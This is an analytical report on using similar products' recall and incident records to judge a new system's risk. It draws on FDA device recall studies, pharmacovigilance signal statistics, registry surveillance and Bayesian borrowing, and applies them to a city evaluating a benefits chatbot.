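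Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls had a recall probability 9.31 percentage points higher than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77). This result is better known as an increase of about 81%, but accounts disagree on the comparison group. MedTech Dive compares these devices with the average device, while the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* compares them with devices that had no predicates facing a recall. The calculation uses both groups, dividing the 9.31-point gap from devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls by the average risk for all devices.

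The mix-up matters little in this case. About 94% of the devices had no predicate with an ongoing recall, so their risk must be close to the average. Using their own risk as the base would give an increase of roughly 82% to 86%, if one or two ongoing recalls add no more risk than three. Either way, the probability of a recall rises from about 11% to about 20%. The confidence interval is a bigger source of doubt, because it runs from an increase of 25% of the average risk to an increase of 138%.

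The 81% and sixfold increases are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Everhart and colleagues included less serious Class II recalls, which are far more common. They also counted only ongoing recalls of predicates, whereas Kadakia and colleagues included many that came after clearance.

The warning sign was also rare, as only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. At a 20% risk of recall, they would account for about 57 of the 4,007 recalled devices. A buyer who rejected all 280 would have avoided about 1.4% of the recalled devices, and about four in five of those it rejected would have had no recall during the study.

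Devices also had a higher risk of recall if they cited more predicates or if their newest predicate was more recent. The University of Minnesota's account suggests that people may understand the safety of newer predicates less well, and that new combinations of devices can have unexpected effects. This is an argument against a city relying heavily on a comparison with a chatbot that another city launched a few months ago.

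McCarty (2023), in *JAMA article says three recalls for predicate devices drives recalls*, reports that the researchers found no discernible link between recalls and technological differences from the predicate. Technical similarity may matter less than regulators assume, or running an algorithm on public summaries may be a crude way to measure it.

These are averages over thousands of devices, and predicting individual recalls is harder. *A Deep Learning Approach for Predicting FDA's 510(k) Medical Device Recalls* comes closer to testing this, using a model that learns from the network of predicate citations. On 45,398 devices cleared between 2003 and 2020, the model predicted recalls earlier and more accurately than previous methods. A device's ancestry therefore seems to help predict recalls, but a model can outperform earlier methods and still not give a buyer a reliable forecast for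 one product.

### What else could produce the pattern

Some kinds of device are recalled more often than others. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 6.2% of plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of other 510(k) devices. Within plastic surgery, the rate ranged from 4.1% to 14.6% by subcategory. A predicate and its successor are nearly always the same kind of product, so these differences alone can make recalls appear to pass from one to the other.

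Suppose a market has 10,000 pumps and 10,000 scalpels, each cleared by comparison with one earlier device of the same kind, called its predicate. Every pump, old or new, has a 20% chance of being recalled, and every scalpel has a 2% chance. A predicate's recall does not change its successor's chance of being recalled.

| | New pumps | New scalpels | All new devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate had a recall | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
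| New devices with a recall | 400 | 4 | 404 (18.4%) |
| Predicate had no recall | 8,000 | 9,800 | 17,800 |
| New devices with a recall | 1,600 | 196 | 1,796 (10.1%) |

In this example, devices with a recalled predicate have an 82% higher risk of recall because they are more likely to be pumps, even though no fault passed from one device to the next. The resemblance to the 81% figure is a coincidence, and Everhart and colleagues used statistical models, which can adjust for other characteristics, unlike this raw comparison. The same mechanism can even produce a sixfold ratio. With one pump for every nine scalpels, and recall risks of 5% for pumps and 0.1% for scalpels, the spurious ratio is about 7.5.

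Matching by product type removes this problem, because pumps in the table have a 20% risk whether or not their predicates had a recall. The sixfold ratio therefore depends heavily on how well Kadakia and colleagues matched their devices. AI buyers face the same difficulty. A city might find that benefits chatbots whose comparators had problems have more incidents than parking chatbots whose comparators had none, but it would learn only that benefits are a riskier subject than parking.

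Matching by type doesn't account for differences in how companies handle recalls. A recall requires a company to notice a fault and act on it, so a careful manufacturer may recall two generations of a device while a careless one recalls neither. Because a company's habits carry over to its next product, a predicate's recall would then still help predict a successor's recall, but it would be little help in predicting harm to patients. Researchers could check for this by analyzing pairs of devices from the same company separately from pairs made by different companies.

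Eric Henry, an adviser on quality and regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, raised other objections in Schmitt (2023), *Expert*. He said that companies correct their products all the time and every such correction counts as a recall, so concern should focus on Class I recalls. Kadakia and colleagues studied only Class I recalls, so this objection applies mainly to the larger study.

Henry also argued that a predicate's recall may come from a later change to the product or from unforeseen circumstances, and that the company may have fixed the fault. That is probably true of many recalls. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. But recalls with causes unrelated to the successor can't explain a high ratio. The successors of those predicates would have an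 ordinary risk of recall, so including them would pull the ratio towards 1. Henry's argument is much stronger when a buyer is judging a single product, because the average ratio across hundreds of devices doesn't show whether this predicate's fault is also in the new one.

The reason for a recall would help show whether a new device is likely to have the same problem, but it is often missing. According to the University of Minnesota, predicates with recalls categorized as "miscellaneous" were associated with one of the largest increases in risk. Manufacturers don't have to disclose that a predicate is under recall. Everhart suggests that they should explain why their own device doesn't have the same problem. A city could ask a chatbot supplier for the same explanation about any incident it finds in a similar product.

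### Recalls of AI devices

None of these results is specific to AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) looked at 950 AI devices on the FDA's list and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. There are more recalls than devices because the paper counted a device once for each of its recall numbers, and some devices had many. Faulty diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the 182 recalls.

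Of these recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices. The researchers estimate that 96.6% of the AI devices had no recall in their first year, 93.5% had none within three years and 91.8% had none within five.

The 43.4% probably overstates how early recalls come, because many AI devices, such as those cleared in early 2024, had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall when the study ended. The survival estimates account for this and still show a decline, from 3.4% of devices with a first recall in year one to about 1.5% a year over the next two years and less than 1% a year after that. A comparator that has run for three years without trouble has therefore been through its riskiest period, unlike one that has run for only three months.

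Lee and colleagues tested whether facts about a device other than its predicates were associated with recalls, and found two that were. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, or about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies.

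Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure for fast launches may explain the difference. Larger sales and better fault detection could also explain it. A city that treated recalls as a measure of danger would favour small private suppliers, whose faults may have gone unnoticed.

Clinical testing also mattered in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a dashboard that scores the recall risk of AI devices at clearance. The number of patients in clinical trials influenced its predictions more than any other variable. The dashboard uses the dataset that Lee and colleagues compiled, so the two approaches are not independent, as its paper presents them. Their agreement shows that two methods find the same pattern in the same devices, which is weaker support than a new sample would provide.

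Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether a device's own safety reports are associated with its recall. They followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. Their US reports came from MAUDE. Their European reports were field safety notices, in which manufacturers tell users about a corrective action, from regulators in 18 countries.

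| Where the device had reports | Devices | Devices with a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 16 | 8 | 50.0% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28.0% |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 | 16.7% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

The 50% rate is based on only 16 devices, eight of which were recalled. By a standard calculation, this is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The gap from 2.7% is too large to be chance, but its size is very uncertain.

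The gap also shrinks once the researchers allow for other differences. In their model, which included problem types and whether the device combined software with hardware, devices with reports in both sources had 2.77 times the hazard of a recall. The 95% credible interval, the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.87 to 14.28, so it includes the possibility of no increase. The model estimated the effects of more than 30 variables from 43 recalls and was designed to pull weak effects towards zero. Devices with reports in both sources also tend to have more kinds of problem on file, so the model probably attributes part of their risk to those problems.

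The uncertainty grows when the researchers use these effects to forecast recalls. For a typical device with a European notice about a usage problem and no clinical study, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year is 48.8%. The interval runs from 9.8% to 98.3%, which is so wide that the estimate is almost useless to a buyer.

The table is also a poor test of prediction because the study's methods did not require a report to come before the recall. Publicity about a fault can generate reports, as happened with the Philips breathing machines, and a European notice can announce the same correction that the FDA classifies as a recall. A lack of reports was also a poor guide to whether a device had a recall, since 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no reports in either source.

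The difference between software alone and software combined with equipment may matter most to a buyer of chatbots. Of 664 software-only devices, 14 (2.1%) were recalled, compared with 29 of 239 (12.1%) that combined software with equipment. Software may be safer, or companies may fix it with updates that they don't label as recalls. Lee and colleagues list such updates as a limitation of their study.

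### When premarket evidence doesn't predict recalls

If a device's clinical evidence predicted its recalls well, a buyer could judge a new product on its own tests and pay less attention to similar products. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes a *JAMA* study that tested whether clinical evidence predicts recalls. Maryam Mooghali of Yale and colleagues followed 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that received FDA premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) had a Class I recall.

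The researchers found no consistent predictors among the characteristics of the devices, their main clinical studies or their path through the regulator, though some differences were statistically significant. Serious recalls affected 46.7% of life-supporting or life-sustaining devices and 30.1% of the rest. They also affected 40.0% of devices that the FDA had told companies to keep studying after approval, compared with 22.6% of the others. The FDA may have asked for further studies of devices it already had doubts about.

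This is consistent with the finding that AI devices without validation have more recalls. Lee and colleagues compared devices that had some reported validation with devices that had none, while every device in the newer study had a main clinical study behind its approval. The difference between some testing and none may be easier to detect than the difference between good and mediocre trials. A sample of 193 devices may also be too small to detect moderate effects, so the lack of significant associations doesn't prove that none exist.

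The study also does not bear directly on comparators, since premarket approval does not rely on a predicate. It does, however, explain why incident histories from actual use are hard to replace. The main clinical studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, but the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. Almost 72% of the recalls were caused by faults that existed before the device went on sale, most often in its design, and that the trials had missed.

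Recall rates can also mislead when used to compare types of product. Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval had about seven times the hazard of a Class I recall that 510(k) devices had, although premarket approval requires more evidence. The devices that need clinical trials are riskier to begin with, so their higher recall rate does not mean that the trials make them dangerous.

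### Running the same test on chatbots

A similar study of chatbots would need a list of deployments that includes the ones where nothing went wrong. The AI Incident Database contains only failures, so researchers can't use it alone to calculate how often problems with one product are followed by problems with a similar one. Public inventories such as New York City's are a better starting point, since agencies list their tools whether or not anyone has complained about them.

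Each entry would also need to list the supplier, purpose, base model and version, and dates. With dates, researchers could count only the incidents that a buyer could have known about at approval, which would avoid the timing problem in the device studies. They would have to choose the comparison products before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise, after a chatbot fails, they could too easily find similarities to another one that failed.

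Having enough deployments is a harder requirement. Suppose that 5% of chatbots with clean comparators have a serious incident in their first year, compared with 10% of those with troubled comparators. Researchers would need about 430 chatbots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one in ten serious incidents became known, the observed rates would fall to 0.5% and 1%, and researchers would need about 4,700 chatbots in each group.

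Audits could reduce these numbers, because wrong answers are much more common than serious harm. Auditors would need to ask each chatbot about 250 questions to distinguish one that gives 7% inaccurate answers from one that gives 15%, roughly the range that New York's auditors found for MyCity. If cities asked their chatbots the same questions, researchers could check whether a supplier's or a base model's error rate in one city predicts its error rate in another, without waiting for serious harm to occur.

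## How can a weak signal be told from noise?

Until cities collect that kind of data, a buyer will usually have to make sense of a handful of reports about other people's systems. Drug and device regulators do this every day, and they use the term "signal" for a pattern worth a closer look. *Medical Devices* (2017), a US Government Accountability Office report, gives the FDA's definition of a signal as information that points to a possible new causal link between a device and a harmful event, or to a new aspect of a known link, and that may justify further evaluation. Many signals turn out to have an innocent explanation.

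Suppose three residents of another city complain that a chatbot misquoted a deadline. Their complaints would read the same whether they were the first to notice a fault that had affected thousands of people or had met three unrelated errors among millions of correct answers.

### Comparing reports with reports

Analysts who have reports on a product but don't know how much it is used can check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of those reports. This is called disproportionality analysis. In an invented example, a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes has 40 reports in a database, 12 of them (30%) about misidentification. All other products together have 1,000 reports, 60 of them (6%) about misidentification.

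| | Misidentification | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| All other products | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (12/40) ÷ (60/1,000) = 0.30 ÷ 0.06 = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead, meaning the number of misidentification reports for each report of anything else:

ROR = (12/28) ÷ (60/940) ≈ 6.7

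The two measures are nearly equal when the problem is a small share of every product's reports. Here it makes up 30% of the product's reports, so the odds ratio is higher.

Both ratios are uncertain because they rest on few reports. For the odds ratio, the usual 95% confidence interval comes from the four counts:

ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/12 + 1/28 + 1/60 + 1/940)

This gives a range of 3.3 to 13.9. The 1/12 term, from the 12 misidentification reports, contributes about 60% of the uncertainty, so adding thousands of reports on other products would barely narrow the range.

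*Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment*, a study of drug reports, uses a common set of thresholds: the lower end of the odds ratio's interval must exceed 1, and there must be a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts depart from an even pattern. The instrument passes easily, with a chi-square of about 34. But there is no agreed standard. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* requires a PRR of at least 3, so a product with a PRR of 2.5 could be a signal under the first set of rules but not the second.

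### Shrinking the ratios that rest on little data

Suppose a second instrument has a single report, which happens to be about misidentification. The expected number of such reports is the instrument's total reports multiplied by the share of all reports in the database that are about misidentification. For the second instrument, compared with the same 1,000 reports, this is 1 × 61 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.06, so its one report is about 16 times the expected number. For the first instrument, the expected number is 40 × 72 ÷ 1,040, or about 2.8, so its 12 reports are only 4.3 times the expected number. By this ratio, the instrument with one report looks far worse.

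Shrinkage corrects for this. In the version that *Cardiovascular Toxicities of Ibrutinib* applies to cancer drug reports, the analyst adds half a report to both numbers:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

The first instrument's ratio falls slightly, from 4.3 to 3.8, while the second's falls from 16 to 2.7. The method is Bayesian because it in effect starts with a weak belief that the true ratio is about 1, which twelve reports can override but one can't. Under the same model, the 95% range for the first instrument runs from about 2.0 to 6.2. The second's runs from 0.2 to 8.3, which includes 1, the ratio expected if nothing is unusual.

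When a high ratio is based on sparse data, shrinkage prevents false alarms but may delay a true one. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib*, which traces shrinkage to the World Health Organization's Uppsala Monitoring Centre, instead credits it with reducing false negatives.

### Why neither ratio is a rate of harm

The PRR formula doesn't include the number of tests run, so a PRR of 5 does not mean that the instrument misidentifies microbes five times as often as other products. Its 12 reports would be about one for every 8,300 tests if laboratories had run 100,000 tests on it, and one for every 830,000 if they had run ten million, but the PRR would be 5 in both cases.

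The ratios can also move when the product's misidentification rate hasn't changed at all:

| What changes | This product | Other products | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 of 40 | 60 of 1,000 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| The supplier prevents 20 reports of an unrelated fault | 12 of 20 | 60 of 1,000 | 10.0 | 23.5 |
| The product develops many other faults | 12 of 200 | 60 of 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
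| A news story prompts 20 users to report old misidentifications | 32 of 60 | 60 of 1,000 | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| A rival gets 400 misidentification reports | 12 of 40 | 460 of 1,400 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Five of the 12 reports are duplicates | 7 of 35 | 60 of 1,000 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The ratio gives perverse results in the second and third rows. A supplier that fixes an unrelated fault doubles its misidentification signal, and a product that breaks in many other ways loses the signal altogether. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of the method, criticizes several published analyses for treating such ratios as evidence of incidence or causation. It still describes the method as irreplaceable for quickly spotting rare, unpredictable drug reactions, provided that someone also reads the individual reports.

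### What creates false signals and hides real ones

Publicity can produce the pattern in the fourth row. FDA officials told GAO that media attention or a lawsuit can prompt reports of events that happened long before. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes that ratios are less sensitive than raw counts to general publicity about a product. This holds when a story prompts more reports of every kind, because each fault's share then stays roughly the same, but a story about one fault raises that fault's share. The best check is to sort reports by event date rather than arrival date, but about a third of the FDA's reports on AI devices have no event date.

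The fifth row is masking, in which one heavily reported product raises the background rate of a problem and hides the same problem in other products. Reports on COVID-19 vaccines had this effect in the EU's database of suspected drug reactions. Researchers recalculated 52 drug signals without the vaccine reports and found that the vaccines had masked five of them. For heavy menstrual bleeding with the blood-disorder drug caplacizumab, the lower end of the odds ratio's confidence interval was 0.98 with the vaccine reports, just too low to count as a signal, and 3.47 without them. The vaccine reports had also created one false signal, so excluding a dominant product can remove false signals as well as reveal hidden ones.

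The FDA's reports on AI devices are just as lopsided. Of the 943 that Babic and colleagues collected, 319 concern one system for identifying microbes, and most of those describe misidentifications. A competing product with misidentification in 12 of its 40 reports would look about average against the full set. An analyst could leave out the dominant system and recalculate in minutes, but would know to do so only after looking at the list of products.

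Duplicates are common too. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21,645,384 records from the FDA's drug database and removed 3,363,487 of them, or 15.5%, as duplicates. Its method keeps one record for each case number. Some duplicates probably remain, because the method would miss reports of the same event that a hospital and a manufacturer had filed under different numbers.

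The number of false signals also grows with the number of comparisons. A database with 100 products and 50 kinds of problem has 5,000 product–problem pairs. Suppose 20 of these involve a real excess and the method catches 15. With a lower 95% bound as the test, about 2.5% of the other 4,980 pairs, or around 125, will pass by chance, so only 15 of some 140 signals would be real. Repeating the search every month produces more false signals. The European guideline advises limiting them by requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio, because a real but moderate risk may never produce a high ratio. A buyer who reads about one alarming ratio should ask how many others the analyst calculated.

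The hypothetical city would learn little from applying these statistics to the AI Incident Database. The method assumes that most other products in the background don't cause the problem in question. But every chatbot gives wrong answers, and the rest of the database is a mixture of deepfakes, car crashes and biased hiring tools. A supplier's own complaint log would be far more useful. A supplier serving 30 cities could check whether wrong deadlines make up an unusual share of one city's complaints, and whether that city loads its documents differently.

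### A hazard that reports showed 22 years late

Statistical methods cannot detect a problem that nobody reports. Surgeons use power morcellators to cut tissue, such as fibroids (noncancerous growths in the uterus), into pieces small enough to remove through tiny incisions. If a supposed fibroid is really a cancer, the device can spread it through the abdomen. The FDA cleared the first power morcellator in 1991 and, according to GAO, knew then that the devices could spread tissue. But it received its first reports of cancer spreading after fibroid surgery only in December 2013, around the time the press began to cover one patient's case.

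The delay occurred even though the mechanism was known. GAO found 30 articles published between 1980 and 2012 that mentioned the risk of spreading tissue or the need to remove every fragment. Labels on 12 of the 25 devices that the FDA cleared recommended using a bag when cutting tissue that might be cancerous. But doctors believed that a hidden cancer of this kind was very rare, occurring in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients. Staff at two hospitals and a physician group also told GAO that, before the FDA's warning in November 2014, doctors would probably not have considered such a case reportable, because the device had cut and removed tissue as intended.

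After the first reports arrived, the FDA quickly assembled a review team, went through the published studies and estimated in April 2014 that about 1 in 350 women having fibroid surgery had an unsuspected uterine sarcoma. One professional society disputed the figure and proposed 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 2,000. By September 2016 the agency had 285 reports of cancer spreading, only five of which involved operations after the November 2014 warning.

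A benefits chatbot could hide a hazard in the same way. If its answer is correct but incomplete, and a resident misses out on a second benefit she never asked about, everyone involved will think the chatbot worked.

### A hazard that a registry caught

A registry records every procedure of a given kind, whether or not anything goes wrong, so it provides the total that report databases lack and that is needed to calculate a complication rate. *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (Resnic, Majithia and colleagues, 2017) used a US registry of procedures to open blocked heart arteries. Cardiologists often reach the heart through an artery in the groin and then have to seal the hole. People already suspected that Mynx, an implantable device for sealing it, caused more complications than its rivals.

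Researchers compared 73,124 patients who received the Mynx closure device between January 2011 and September 2013 with similar patients who received other closure devices. Vascular complications, such as bleeding at the puncture site, occurred in 1.2% of the Mynx patients and 0.8% of the others, a relative risk of 1.59 (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.78). The first alerts came within 12 months, and data from a separate group of 48,992 patients treated in 2014 and 2015 confirmed all the alerts.

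The added risk from the Mynx closure device would be hard to detect from reports. A cardiologist who used it on 250 patients would expect three complications instead of two, and no single case would look odd because bleeding happens with every closure device.

*Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, by Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, describes the method in more detail. A statistical model estimated each patient's chance of receiving Mynx from 15 characteristics, including age, diabetes and kidney function. The software then paired each Mynx patient with someone who had nearly the same chance but received another device within six months. It repeated the matching every quarter and raised an alert when the difference in complications was too large to attribute to chance, after correcting for repeated looks at the data. Matching can't account for what the registry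 doesn't record, such as exactly where the doctor punctured the artery. The registry also follows patients only until they leave hospital.

Majithia and colleagues also reran the surveillance with cases going back to July 2009. The alert would have come a year earlier, in the third quarter of 2010. They estimate that a recall then could have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That looks too high, because it appears to count every complication among later Mynx patients. Most of those patients would presumably have received another closure device, with a complication rate of 0.73%, so the number avoided would be closer to 400.

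Active surveillance of this kind is still rare. Holtzman and Redberg (2025) report in *From Registry to Reality* that the FDA's national system began monitoring just two devices in December 2024 and had published no results by late 2025. They add that US health records don't consistently identify which implant a patient received. Chatbot suppliers have a similar problem, because conversation logs are of limited use for comparing versions unless each entry records which version answered.

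### Learning from a single report

A single report can't show how often a product fails, but it can show how it can fail. A consumer heart monitor that uses machine learning to detect irregular rhythms gave five people a reading of normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack, and at least one of them delayed going to hospital because of it. The monitor had worked as designed, and its label warned that it could not detect heart attacks, but a frightened person who reads "normal" is likely to conclude that the heart is fine. One of these reports would have been enough to show a designer or buyer that the word "normal" is dangerous. Similarly, if a benefits chatbot answers "I found no matching programme", a resident may wrongly conclude that she does not qualify.

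A report can establish how a system caused harm only if it describes the steps that led to the harm. The FDA's reports on machine-learning devices include two deaths that illustrate this. In one, an ultrasound scan missed a leaking heart valve because the user had replaced the manufacturer's imaging settings, and the signs of the leak did not appear on the screen. An engineer can load those settings and check. In the other, an anonymous reporter wrote that insulin-dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too fast and mentioned a death, but gave no details of any case, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. That report might be right and is worth following up, but it doesn't show how the software would have caused the harm.

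Those reports also bear on where a buyer should look for mechanisms. Babic and colleagues mention earlier research on reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that mistakes in use were particularly likely to cause harm. It covered 266 reports on 25 devices that demonstrably used machine learning:

| Main problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device failed to capture data, or captured bad data | 218 | 82% |
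| The algorithm or other software | 28 | 11% |
| The user entered wrong settings or positioned something wrongly | 11 | 4% |
| Someone used the device for the wrong purpose or against instructions | 7 | 3% |

The 82% figure is less informative than it looks because one model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Most of the data failures were mechanical, such as a scanner arm that moved on its own. Among reports on the other devices, as many as 30% could involve algorithm errors. This is another example of masking, since the many reports about one machine, mostly unrelated to machine learning, can hide a higher rate of algorithm errors on other devices.

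Harm was more common in the reports about use. Patients were harmed in 10 of these 18 reports (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 about the device (13%), a relative risk of 4.2 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Two things probably inflate this ratio. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause harm even if it hasn't, whereas a harmless user mistake often has no reason to be reported. Manufacturers also filed 241 of the 266 reports, so the label "use error" often comes from the company that made the device.

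Even with a smaller ratio, the finding matters to a city. Suppose a report from elsewhere describes staff who loaded last year's income limits into a chatbot, or a resident who left out a fact that changed its answer. The report is relevant even if that chatbot runs on a different model, because the buyer's own staff and residents can make the same mistakes.

### Four ways to respond

Majithia and colleagues note that nobody has fully settled what should follow a safety alert. They recommend deciding on thresholds in advance, and weighing how serious the harm is, how certain the signal is and how badly people need the device. A hint of extra deaths may justify acting on weaker evidence than a clear excess of bruises. Applied to the city's chatbot, that reasoning leads to four responses:

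| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it, and write down why | The report is a duplicate, the system played no part in the harm, or the proposed chatbot can't fail that way | Another city's chatbot submitted a form wrongly, and this one can't submit forms |
| Question the supplier | The event seems real but its cause is unclear, and the harm is limited or reversible | A newspaper reports a wrong deadline but doesn't print the conversation |
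| Test for the mechanism | The report explains how the failure happened, and the proposed system has the same weak point | A chatbot mixed up two versions of a rent document that staff had loaded |
| Stop until someone explains it | The harm would be severe or hard to undo, the weak point may be present, and the supplier can't rule it out | A chatbot on the same platform showed one resident another's case file |

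A high reporting ratio belongs in the second row until someone can propose how the failure happens. It then becomes a reason to test.

Testing for a mechanism takes far fewer questions than measuring a rate of serious errors. Staff can load both versions of the rent documents into a trial copy and ask 300 questions whose answers differ between the versions. If the chatbot gets all 300 right, the rule of three puts its error rate in that situation below about 1%. That is far from enough to show a rate of 10 serious errors per million conversations, but it covers the one situation that has already gone wrong elsewhere. If the chatbot gets 40 wrong, the city has found the fault before any resident has relied on the chatbot.

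A pause also hurts residents who would have got a correct answer at midnight and must now wait for the office to open. The city can be cautious about a new chatbot while its telephone line still works, much as Majithia and colleagues argue that few extra complications should be tolerated from closure devices that most procedures could do without. The city should also name in advance the evidence that would end the pause, such as the supplier's log of the leaked case file and a failed attempt to reproduce the leak. Otherwise, an unresolved weak signal can block a good system for years.

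## How far should a similar system's record move the estimate for a new one?

Testing a chatbot with 300 questions about rent documents can show whether it has one known fault, but not whether it meets the city's limit of 10 serious errors per million conversations. Other chatbots have far longer records, but those records may not reflect how this one will perform. Statisticians who work on clinical trials face the same problem with data from earlier trials. They give the old data less weight than the new data, a method they call borrowing.

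Borrowing from a similar system's record relies on Bayesian statistics. An analyst first writes down how plausible each possible value is (the prior), then revises this when new data arrive (the posterior). The FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) accepts clinical data on very similar products as a source for the prior, and calls for companies to include unfavourable studies along with favourable ones. The FDA's draft guidance for medicines, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), cites Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022. Rebyota's main trial borrowed from an earlier trial of the same product, which is much easier to defend than borrowing from the record of a rival's chatbot.

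### Counting an old conversation as a tenth of a new one

The simplest version is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed as a general tool. It starts from the likelihood, which measures how well each possible error rate would have predicted the old record. The analyst raises the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

prior for the new system ∝ (likelihood of the old record)ʷ × starting prior

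If the weight w is 1, an old observation counts as much as a new one, and if w is 0, the old record drops out and only the starting prior remains. In between, the prior keeps its centre but becomes wider. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) notes that the prior's effective sample size, the amount of new data it is worth, is roughly w times the size of the old record. With a weight of 0.1, four million old conversations count as about 400,000 new ones.

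Ibrahim and Chen illustrate the benefit with an animal experiment. Four of 50 exposed animals develop a tumour, compared with none of 50 unexposed ones. That difference alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). If a long series of past experiments shows that the tumour is extremely rare in that strain, the same four cases are strong evidence of an effect.

### The calculation for the city

Suppose the city finds three benefits chatbots with both an error count and a conversation count. The figures are invented.

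| Comparator | Serious errors on record | Conversations | Errors per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2.0 million | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 million | 2 |
| Third | 9 | 1.5 million | 6 |
| Pooled | 16 | 4.0 million | 4 |

The Gamma-Poisson model suits rare events like these. The Poisson part gives the chance of a given number of errors when errors are independent and occur at a steady rate. The Gamma part is a curve showing how plausible each possible rate is. Two numbers define the curve, and they can be read as a count of errors and a count of conversations. Dividing the first by the second gives the average rate.

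If the true rate is λ, the likelihood of m errors in T conversations is proportional to λᵐ × e^(−λT). Raising that to the power w multiplies both m and T by w. With a starting prior of Gamma(a, b), the result is

Gamma(a + w × m, b + w × T)

and a pilot with k errors in n conversations then gives

Gamma(a + w × m + k, b + w × T + n)

*An Adaptive Information Borrowing Platform Design for Testing Drug Candidates of COVID-19* uses the same algebra, with time under observation in place of conversations.

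The city starts with a and b at zero and sets w at 0.1. This gives 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 errors and 0.1 × 4.0 million = 0.4 million conversations, so the prior is Gamma(1.6, 0.4 million). Its average is still 4 per million. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10 per million can be calculated in a spreadsheet as 1 − GAMMA.DIST(10, 1.6, 2.5, TRUE), where 2.5 is 1 ÷ 0.4, and it comes to 5.4%.

This result depends partly on the choice to start from zeros, which favours rates close to zero. Starting with a = 1 instead, which treats all rates as equally plausible, raises the 5% to 17%. There is a good case for making a = 1 the default, because without any borrowing it reproduces the rule of three, under which 300,000 conversations without a serious error leave a 5% chance of a rate above 10 per million. The figures below keep the zeros, so they somewhat favour the chatbot.

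### What happens when most errors go unrecorded

The calculation so far assumes that all the comparators' serious errors became known. If only one in ten did, the 16 recorded errors represent about 160, or 40 per million conversations. The city adjusts for this by multiplying the number of conversations in the formula by the reporting fraction, because a conversation whose error has a one-in-ten chance of discovery counts as a tenth of a fully observed one. The prior becomes Gamma(1.6, 0.04 million), and the chance of exceeding the limit rises from about 5% to 87%.

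The table repeats the calculation for other weights and reporting fractions. Each cell is the chance that the true rate exceeds 10 per million.

| Weight on the comparators | All errors on record | Half on record | One in ten on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 28% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 29% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 27% | 97% |

Quadrupling the weight moves the first column by about 8 points and hardly changes the middle column. Moving along any row, which changes the reporting fraction, changes the answer from "probably fine" to "probably not". The weight shrinks errors and conversations by the same factor, so it changes the certainty around the average rate but not the average itself. The reporting fraction shrinks only the conversations, so it changes the average. How anyone would have learned of an error therefore deserves more of a buyer's time than whether two chatbots are 10% or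 20% alike.

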